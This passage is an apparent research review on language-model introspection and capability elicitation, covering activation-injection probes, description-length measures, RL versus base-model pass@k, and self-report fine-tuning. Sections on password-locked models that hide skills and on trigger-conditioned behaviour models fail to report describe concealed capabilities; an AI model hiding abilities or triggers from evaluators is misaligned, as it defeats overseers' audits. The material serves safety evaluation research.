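| Released base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

A network with random weights has learned nothing and can't introspect, but the probe still found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. It scored 11.3% with shuffled labels, a control similar in purpose to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. The probe can work here because attention copies traces of a large disturbance to later tokens even without training. In other untrained networks, with no question about an injection in the prompt, a probe could still locate an even stronger disturbance after 256 more tokens of text. The trace disappeared when the researchers blocked attention to the altered sentence.

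So the presence of this information provides almost no evidence about introspection. In training, the model learned to turn the information into an answer, without the 288 labeled examples that each probe received. It learned this before any preference training, unlike the models that Macar and colleagues tested for yes-or-no detection. Rubin and colleagues point out that the two tasks are different, so the results don't conflict.

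The scores of 37.7% and 89.6% came from the same model and the same question, with only the injected layer changed, so a single score can mislead. An evaluator who tested only layer 6 would have concluded that the model was poor at locating injections. Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after trying many, including the layer and strength at which the model did best.

These results also make it harder to apply Song and colleagues' criterion, which counts a report as introspection if an outsider would need a compute-intensive probe to learn the same thing. Here a linear probe, which takes very little compute once someone has the activations, did better than the model. Someone could reply that the compute used to train the probe should count too, or that an ordinary outsider has no access to activations. The model has privileged access to the location of the injection compared with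 someone who sees only text, but probably not compared with a researcher who can examine the network.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes how models may produce these answers. Its test offered ten positions and the answer "none", and scored only the first word, so no other model had to grade the answers. Three models found the position on 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, but the researchers had selected the concepts because they worked well. One or two attention heads, the units that fetch information from other tokens, helped select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different position, the models tended to report that one. Other heads influenced whether a model reported a position at all.

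### Evidence for second-order monitoring

Singh and colleagues distinguish first-order processing, in which a model simply uses its internal states, from second-order monitoring, in which it represents something about them, such as that one of them is abnormal. A thermostat is like the first case because it responds to the temperature of a room without representing the fact that it is responding. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations, but this dependence alone is not considered introspection. For example, a model uses an internal representation of sentiment when it judges a film review to be positive.

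No accuracy score can settle which of these is happening, as the rule that prints "my activations were altered" shows. Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would make monitoring more likely, without proving it:

- The signal should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing, if that is what it is supposed to represent.
- The model should use the signal for other purposes, such as becoming more cautious or correcting an answer.
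- The signal should follow what it is supposed to represent and not just a cue that usually accompanies it. If injections tend to make activations larger, researchers should test large activations without an injection and injections that leave the size unchanged.

Macar and colleagues found features that respond to many injected directions, and they ruled out vector size as the explanation for which concepts the model detects. But the signal may not extend far beyond injected concepts. In a preliminary experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a pattern taken from a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. This raised "yes" answers to the introspection question by only 2 percentage points on average, compared with 16.6 for debatable questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

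Lindsey has the most suggestive evidence that a model checks its earlier activations when deciding whether it meant to say something. The experiment forced the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the bread vector to the activations from before the forced word, the model accepted the word as intended. It did this without being told about injected thoughts. A first-order explanation is still possible, since "bread" may have seemed to fit once something related to it was already active.

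Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated a second-order representation directly, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say none of their results requires one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* calls for evidence that the process being reported and the report share a cause inside the model. To show second-order monitoring, researchers would also have to find the part of the network that represents the state as abnormal. They could then disable that part and check whether the reports stop while the model keeps using the state normally.

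## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments on reasoning

A higher score after further training doesn't show whether the training brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Suppose the boy and the girl from the classroom example both fail at long division without help, then both get full marks after some help. She needed one reminder and he needed a whole lesson, so the difference is how much the teacher had to tell them.

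### Counting the bits that training supplies

Donoway and colleagues measure that amount for a model using excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of generalizable information that the model learns from its training examples. EDL builds on loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. If that probability is *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits. An even guess between yes and no therefore has a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 93% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.1 bits.

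To calculate EDL, researchers record the loss on each training example before the model learns from it. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, then add up the differences:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right],$$

where *ℓ* is the loss on question *xᵢ* with label *yᵢ*, *θ*ᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after the first *i* − 1 examples, and *θ*\* for the final weights.

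Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Both start with a loss of 1 bit, the same as guessing, and finish at 0.1. The first model stays at 1 bit for 10 examples and then drops straight to 0.1, so its EDL is 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples and averages 0.55, so its EDL is 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 450 bits. The second model needed 50 times as much information to reach the same loss.

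Donoway and colleagues explain the bits as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the questions and a copy of the untrained model, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so a label takes few bits if the model gives it a high probability. After each label, both train their copies on it. For the first model, the whole message takes 109 bits. Sending 1,000 new labels using the finished model would still take 100 bits, and the remaining 9 are the information the model absorbed from the labels.

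Each further example should add less information than the last if the model already has the skill. When training has to teach the skill, the information per example can rise for a while, because the model may need several pieces of the skill before any of them helps. Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in Llama and Qwen models. When they taught models a skill such as multiplication in advance, the information needed for a related task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, leaving nothing general to learn, EDL fell almost to zero.

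Other experiments also suggest that bringing out an existing skill takes little information. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits in a single example could sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance, while teaching a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the targeted performance gap. A hundred 32-bit numbers can hold at most 3,200 bits, so most of the skill must have been in the other weights.

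EDL has several limits. It depends on the training algorithm, since a more aggressive learning rate may make early predictions worse and the final loss lower, both of which raise EDL. It counts what a model learns about the form of an answer, such as starting with "The answer is", unless researchers score only the answer itself. It measures improvement in prediction, which could come from a sound method or a shortcut. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, but the main dispute about reasoning concerns reinforcement learning.

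Something essential can also be missing when the EDL is small. Suppose the boy knows the four steps of long division (divide, multiply, subtract, bring down) but not their order. There are 24 possible orders, so identifying the right one takes only about 4.6 bits. By that measure he looks much like the girl, even though he can't do long division without knowing the order.

### Models with a deliberately hidden skill

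Researchers can check elicitation methods on models whose abilities they know in advance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used password-locked models like those in *The Elicitation Game*. Each model imitated a much weaker one unless it was given the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password.

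| Training used to recover the skill | Result |
|---|---|
| One good worked solution | Often recovered most of the skill on tasks that call for a long answer, such as coding and math |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Took a few hundred examples |
| Solutions from a weaker model | Recovered part of the skill, however many the researchers used |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own graded answers | Recovered most of the skill in coding and in criticizing code, but did worse on math |

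One worked solution is unlikely to have taught a model to code. Pythia-1B, the weak model that the locked one imitated, had trained on good solutions to a tenth of the problems and still coded poorly. Pythia-1B is smaller, though, and may have been less able to learn. Stronger evidence comes from models that the researchers had locked on both coding and math. Training these models on solutions in one subject also recovered their ability in the other, even when each subject had its own password, and math solutions would not normally teach a model to program.

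The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret without knowing in advance whether the model has a hidden skill. In one version, the model wrote two solutions to each of 1,100 problems in each of 12 rounds, for a total of 26,400 graded answers. That is enough feedback to improve a model with nothing hidden, so an evaluator who saw only the final score couldn't tell whether training had recovered a hidden skill or taught a new one. Failure doesn't show that the skill is missing, either. Training went badly on math even though the locked model had the skill, because the model imitated Pythia-1B, which solved math problems so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward.

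Greenblatt and colleagues point out that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. In a small test, toy models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that acquired it later.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This often raises scores a lot. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models could not.

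Researchers gave base models and trained versions of them many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but lowered it with 256.

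A two-problem test shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

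Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without giving them new ways to reason. On a set of hard competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. One would expect this if the stronger model's solutions had supplied something new.

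Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a mechanism that could hold reinforcement learning back. A common method compares each attempt with the average for its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), *r̄* and *σᵣ* are the group's average and standard deviation, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all the attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every *Âᵢ* is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

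Cai and colleagues got around this by adding solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve and trained it on the teacher's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, compared with 0.5 points below them after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training can therefore extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but the added ability may have come from the teacher. Sixty solutions are few compared with the rest of a model's training, but they contain a lot of text.

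### Why many attempts can mislead

A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt will solve it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Many of these studies use the American competition AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that can't do a problem at all and guesses at random among these 1,000 answers is right 0.1% of the time with one attempt. Its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or 22.6%, with 256 attempts and 64% with 1,024.

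Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small base model, Qwen3-4B, and its trained version on 120 AIME problems:

| Attempts | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

The tie at 256 attempts could mean that the base model was able to work out as many of the problems as the trained one, or that its more varied answers were right by luck more often. Guessing evenly among the possible answers would score only 22.6%, which can't account for the whole 61.6%, but a model that can narrow the answer down to a plausible range would do much better by luck.

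Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school math problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and to five of six AIME problems. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. Luck therefore doesn't explain the whole result, although six AIME problems are too few to show how much it does explain.

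*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a certain share of a model's attempts succeed. With a threshold of 5%, the model that guesses among 1,000 answers would almost always score zero. This measure changes the rankings of popular training methods. Any threshold above zero also excludes some real but rare successes, so the choice of threshold depends on how reliable an ability has to be before it counts.

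### Practicing single steps and learning to combine them

A model can know how to do every step of a solution and still rarely solve the whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem in which a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem on about 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the problem on about 17% of attempts (0.7⁵).

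Wang and colleagues tested the idea with made-up algebraic systems that couldn't have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The success rate on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. They count a problem as beyond a model's capability if the model fails all of a large number of attempts, such as 128, and by that definition they conclude that training created a new capability by sharpening old ones.

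Their example doesn't quite support that conclusion. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether training created the ability therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed before training. Training did give a user who asks once a reasonable chance of a correct answer.

Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the model can combine the steps, and other experiments suggest that it often can't. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of math skills, with each skill taught separately. The models often exceeded 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems made of chains of small calculations. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if the model had already seen worked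 examples with two parts. Without those examples it didn't help at all, even though the model could do the separate parts.

These results conflict with a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan's group, which *Select and Improve* describes as showing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Models can certainly extend a way of combining skills once they have one:

- For *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined ordinary problems into two-part ones for training. A model with 4 billion parameters then scored 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the ordinary problems alone.
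- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which a player has to combine given numbers to reach a target. To get 40 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, one can calculate (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training, and forms of expression they hadn't met.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined problems carried over to the separate skills better than practice on the separate skills carried over to combined problems.

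A model's score on long problems can rise for two different reasons. If training on single steps is enough to raise it, the model already knew how to chain steps but made too many mistakes in them. If the model also needs examples of chaining, as in *Select and Improve*, those examples taught it to chain steps. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by training one copy of the model on single steps alone and another on single steps plus a few short chains.

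### Borrowing a few words from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the words in a solution that make the trained model better than the base model. In their main run, the base model scored 10.0% on the 120 AIME problems with one attempt each, and the trained model scored 19.3%. The trained model begins nearly every solution with "Alright", so they forced the base model to begin with that word and let it write the rest. In another test, they let the base model write the solution but used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's.

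| How the solution was written | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| The same start, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7 | 51 |
| The trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 | 100 |

The word "Alright" is the same for every problem and gives no information about any answer, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics. It would be a fair repair under METR's rule for hints, because the same text is used for every task. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's own training data. It may just prompt the model to work in a careful style it had already learned, much as "Let's think step by step" does.

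Random rewards offer a similar test because they carry no information about which answers are right. If scores rise anyway, the skill must have come from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025), which reexamined the training signals in reinforcement learning, as evidence that such training mainly brings out solutions the base model could already find. Similarly, when Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's poor answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks.

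The tokens borrowed from the trained model made up only about 4% of the text, but they could in principle have carried the whole solution. On problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row, the successful solutions contained about 240 borrowed tokens each. Even if each token were a choice between just two options, 240 of them could carry 240 bits, and it takes only 10 bits to pick one answer out of 1,000.

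The borrowed tokens also changed what the base model wrote next. The average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's. In one solution, after the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809, the trained model supplied "Wait", and the base model then checked for double counting.

About three-quarters of the replacements in the trained model's successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were words like "Wait". When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. A pause helps only where there is something to check, and the trained model was better at finding those places.

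The most informative control is the row that uses the base model's own first choices. It changes the text at the same kind of place but takes no words from the trained model, and it scores 3.7 points lower than the version that does. So the trained model's particular choices matter, though the base model may have nearly made them itself. Adding up −log₂ of the probability that the base model gave each borrowed token would test this. If "Wait" was usually its second choice, training only had to make that token slightly more likely.

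The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. This result weakens one inference from the work of Yue and colleagues. A trained model may have learned something useful even if it does no better than its base model over many attempts, because training also makes its answers less varied.

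### Whether revealing and creating are two ends of a scale

Li and Liu try to settle such cases with "accessible support", the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within a limited budget. Elicitation works within this set, and creation enlarges it. The budget is necessary because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so without a limit almost nothing would count as new.

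They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its base version. The best possible outcome of such training is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *p*₀ is the base model's probability of answer *y* to question *x*, *R* is the reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and *β* is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*⁵, or about 148. If the base model was right 1% of the time, the trained model is right 60% of the time, which would look like a breakthrough on any benchmark. If the base model was right once in a million attempts, the trained model is right about once in 7,000, and nobody would notice.

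Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

| Before training, the behavior is | Example | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Answering in the requested format | Makes it more reliable |
| Rare, but it turns up in repeated attempts | A solution the model finds once in 100 tries | Can make it common |
| Behind a series of unlikely steps | A long task with many uses of tools | Needs search, feedback on partial work or other help to get there |
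| Practically impossible | A fact that the model never met | Needs new information |

The first two are elicitation, and the last two are closer to creation. As Li and Liu acknowledge, the boundaries depend on the number of attempts allowed as well as on the model. For example, the five-step problem of Wang and colleagues would fall in the second row with 1,024 attempts, but would probably look like the third or fourth with 20.

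Experiments on facts also suggest a gradual transition. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a Llama model on the code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each number 50 times. The model later learned 98.4% of the numbers it had given correctly at least once, and 69.7% of the others. On average, it needed 2.9 passes through the training data to learn a number from the first group and 11.4 to learn one from the second. Numbers it had given correctly in at least 10% of attempts took one pass. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because the catalog has nearly 19,000 entries.

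So the probability of success before training forms a scale with no natural point at which revealing a capability becomes creating one, but it isn't the only thing that matters. A password-locked model may almost never show its skill in ordinary attempts, which would put it near the bottom of the table, yet one example can bring the skill back. Li and Liu could reply that their budget also includes some training. Then someone has to decide how much training to allow, and a large enough allowance would include the same training that the evaluator is trying to judge.

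It is better to ask how likely the behavior was before training and how much of it the training examples contained. The locked model was very unlikely to show the behavior before training, and the examples contained very little of it, which suggests that something was blocking a skill the model already had. In another case, the model never produced a particular medical code number in 50 attempts, and the examples contained the whole answer, so the training probably taught it, although the model might have produced it in another 50 attempts.

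## Introspection tests on models fine-tuned to report on themselves

Language models often do badly on questions about themselves. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would reply with an even number. It was right 32.6% of the time, barely better than always giving the most common answer. The model may lack access to such facts, or it may have access but no practice reporting them. Researchers therefore fine-tune models on correct reports about themselves and test them on new questions.

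Singh and colleagues point out that when a fine-tuned model passes an introspection test, this shows only that training can induce such reports, because the training may have installed a mechanism for that one task. Researchers can learn more when the model reports something that was not in the training examples.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues gave a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked it, without a scratchpad, for the second character of the continuation it would write. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, then tested it with questions about the same features on new tasks. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first, to see how well it could predict the first model's behavior.

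| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

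The training examples gave only Llama's most likely answer, yet Llama also became better at predicting how often it would give each of several answers. On a task about animal names, the average gap between its predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 points to 8.7, while the outsider's gap was 21.3. The examples contained no frequencies, so this information must have come from Llama itself.

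Binder and colleagues suggest the mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model works out internally that it would write "Fuji" and later layers pick out the second letter, "u". This would explain why trained models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, since no single forward pass can produce a story. The model could already complete the sentence and spell "Fuji", so training may only have connected the two steps.

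Self-simulation gives Llama privileged access compared with GPT-4o, which doesn't have Llama's weights. But Singh and colleagues note that self-simulation requires no second-order monitoring, and anyone with a copy of Llama can get a better answer by running it. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

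Models may have some of this advantage without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted their own behavior better on average than other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021). They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies with arbitrary words. The fine-tuned model then correctly answered "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. But a model can pass that test by ignoring the question and beginning its reply as usual. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about a feature of the answer instead of the answer itself.

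### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

A model can predict what it will choose without being able to report why. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about the reasons for a choice by giving GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini random preferences. They invented 100 agents, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in five attributes, and the agent picked the one with the higher score:

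$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i a_i.$$

Here *aᵢ* is the option's normalized value on attribute *i*, and *ωᵢ* is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −80, he strongly prefers low ceilings.

The training data included 50 choices by each agent but not the agents' weights. The models' later choices followed those weights closely (*r* = .84 and .87). In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights their choices implied.

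| Weights to report | Stage of training | GPT-4o (*r*) | GPT-4o-mini (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Original model, which can only guess | .10 | −.01 |
| Random | After training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random | After also training on accurate reports for other agents | .74 | .75 |
| The model's own, for new agents | Before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own, for new agents | After training on reports | .71 | .70 |

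The improvement on new agents is the strongest evidence that this kind of training does more than teach models what to report. These agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, appeared in none of the fine-tuning examples, and the models' ideas about what Valjean would want came from earlier training. If fine-tuning had only taught the models a list of answers, their reports about Valjean should not have improved.

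But when the test uses the models' own preferences, they can again answer by guessing. A model may report what someone like Valjean would plausibly care about, without access to how it chooses for him. Training could improve such guesses just by teaching the model to use the scale, for example to give a negative number to an attribute the agent dislikes. To check, researchers could give a second model the same training and have it guess the first model's weights, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

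Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to *say* that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. The model would then be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of examining them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give a similar example of causal bypassing. If a risk-seeking model somehow stopped seeking risks, stored knowledge would still lead it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

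Nobody fine-tuned the models on Valjean's choices, so the stored-knowledge explanation has to work differently for him. A model could still have learned a belief about him in pretraining that guides both its choice and its report. The report would then be accurate even if the model observed nothing about its own decision.

### Reports that follow a change in behavior

Researchers can approximate Morris and Plunkett's example by changing a model's behavior after it has learned to report on itself. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data included no questions about the model's own behavior. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

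Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide more direct evidence. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The training explanations described the model's behavior before this training, but its behavior shifted somewhat as it learned. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. A model that recited the explanations it was trained on would have described the old behavior.

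The effect depended on how the researchers trained the model. They used a second training goal to keep its behavior close to the original. Without that goal, its explanations fitted the original behavior better. The explanations of the model trained with both goals seem to have drawn on the same internal processing as its answers. When Guo and colleagues copied activations from the model's run on one question into its run on another, the effects on the answer and on the explanation were closely correlated (*r* = .89).

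These experiments make it unlikely that the models are repeating stored answers, but they don't show that the models could explain themselves before training. Even if a model's report depends on the behavior it describes, the model may have learned to produce such reports during the experiment.

### One direction for the habit and the report

Some models can describe their habits without being trained to describe them. In 2025, Jan Betley's group fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The examples never called these choices risky, but the models later described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models, fine-tuned to write insecure code, could report that their code was insecure.

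Morris and Plunkett quote Betley's group as unsure whether such a model examines its tendency when asked, or whether the same training produces the tendency and the report separately. Wang, Engels and colleagues found support for a simple version of the second view in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning on risky or safe choices had much the same effect as adding a single fixed vector to the activations, and adding such a vector to the original model also produced the self-description. The vector for safe choices pointed toward words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

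Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reduced the training to almost the smallest change possible. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights *W* as they are and trains a small addition. In the smallest version, one layer computes

$$h = Wx + \alpha (Ax)B,$$

where *x* is the layer's input, *A* is a row of numbers, *B* is a column of numbers and *α* is a fixed scale. *Ax* is a single number, so the addition can only push the activations forward or backward along *B*. After this training, models described their habit correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about insecure code. A far larger addition, spread over every layer, reached 100% and 82%.

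On this explanation, the model already had the concept of risk, and training moved both its choices and its self-description toward it. The self-description is accurate because it has the same cause as the choices. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and that using one in place of the other produced correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. They take this as evidence against a unified sense of self. This evidence isn't conclusive, because even a general ability to read one's own tendencies would need a different signal for each tendency.

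A self-report that comes from a constant influence on the model should be less reliable when the behavior appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models learned the behavior almost perfectly but did badly when asked whether they had such a trigger, although Betley's group had obtained better results. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also describes self-reports as getting worse when a trigger controls the behavior. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger therefore can't rely on asking the model.

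The single-vector explanation doesn't easily extend to Plunkett and colleagues' models, which learned 500 different preference weights. One constant vector couldn't represent both Macbeth's preferences about ceilings and Thor's preferences about refrigerators. At the very least, each agent's name would have to produce a different vector.

### Training models to notice injections

Researchers who inject a concept know exactly what they changed, so they can also use injections as training data. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether an injection had occurred and which concept it contained. Fine-tuning raised the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, from detecting 7.9% of injections to detecting 95.5% on concepts it hadn't trained on, and it named the right concept 71.2% of the time. Two of the seven models detected no more than half of the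 injections. None of the seven reported an injection in the main test when there was none, though Gemma 2 9B had a false positive rate of 4% to 6% in a later test.

To find out what the models had learned to detect, Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors in other ways and scaled them all to the same size. The table gives some of the results for Gemma. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that point in unrelated directions.

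| How the researchers made the vector | Similarity to training vectors | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.00 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91 |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64 |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1 |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0 |

The last row isn't surprising, because the training examples included random vectors for the model to reject. But the model had not been trained to ignore principal components, and it missed nearly all of them. It had learned to detect a family of directions, not tampering in general. This is close to the simple alarm rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, except that it responds to the direction of the activations instead of their size.

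Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested whether detecting injections helped the trained models resist them. Singh and colleagues would count this further use of the signal as evidence of monitoring. The injections pushed the models toward wrong answers, and all five models in this test were easier to push after training. Gemma gave the intended wrong answer on 39.6% of trials, up from 14.1% before training. The difference is partly because untrained models often produced garbled text under strong injections. The training also damaged other abilities, and Gemma's score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

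Fonseca Rivera and Africa think that fine-tuning redirected a process the model already had. In Gemma, an injection's effect on the final layer was about as predictable from the injected vector before fine-tuning as after it, so the original model already passed the effect along consistently, and fine-tuning taught it to report it. But this is weak evidence that the original Gemma could notice injections at all, because even the untrained networks that Rubin and colleagues tested passed along traces of an injection.

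In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. They then tested the models on a task not included in the training, picking the stronger of two injections. The table gives averages over many layers and strengths for the training method that worked best on the first task.

| Model | Finding the sentence, before → after (%) | Picking the stronger injection, before → after (%) |
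|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6 → 60.6 | 30.2 → 47.8 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 → 34.7 | 41.6 → 42.5 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 → 28.3 | 44.1 → 48.1 |
| Chance | 10 | 50 |

The gain on the first task is large, especially for the 1B model. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to the second task. There, the 1B model's score rose from 30.2% to 52.2% after a different version of the training, in which it also learned to name the concept. With either version, the 1B model's average ended up close to 50%, the same as a coin toss.

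The untrained model's score is also odd. Each pair of sentences appeared twice, with the strengths swapped, so a model that ignored the injections would score 50%. If the scoring worked as intended, the untrained model picked the weaker injection about 70% of the time, and reversing its answers would have given a higher score than the trained model's average. The training did transfer to some extent, since the 1B model's score at its best combination of layer and strengths rose from 49.9% to 100%. But its overall average was 52.2%, so it can't have done much better than guessing across the other combinations.

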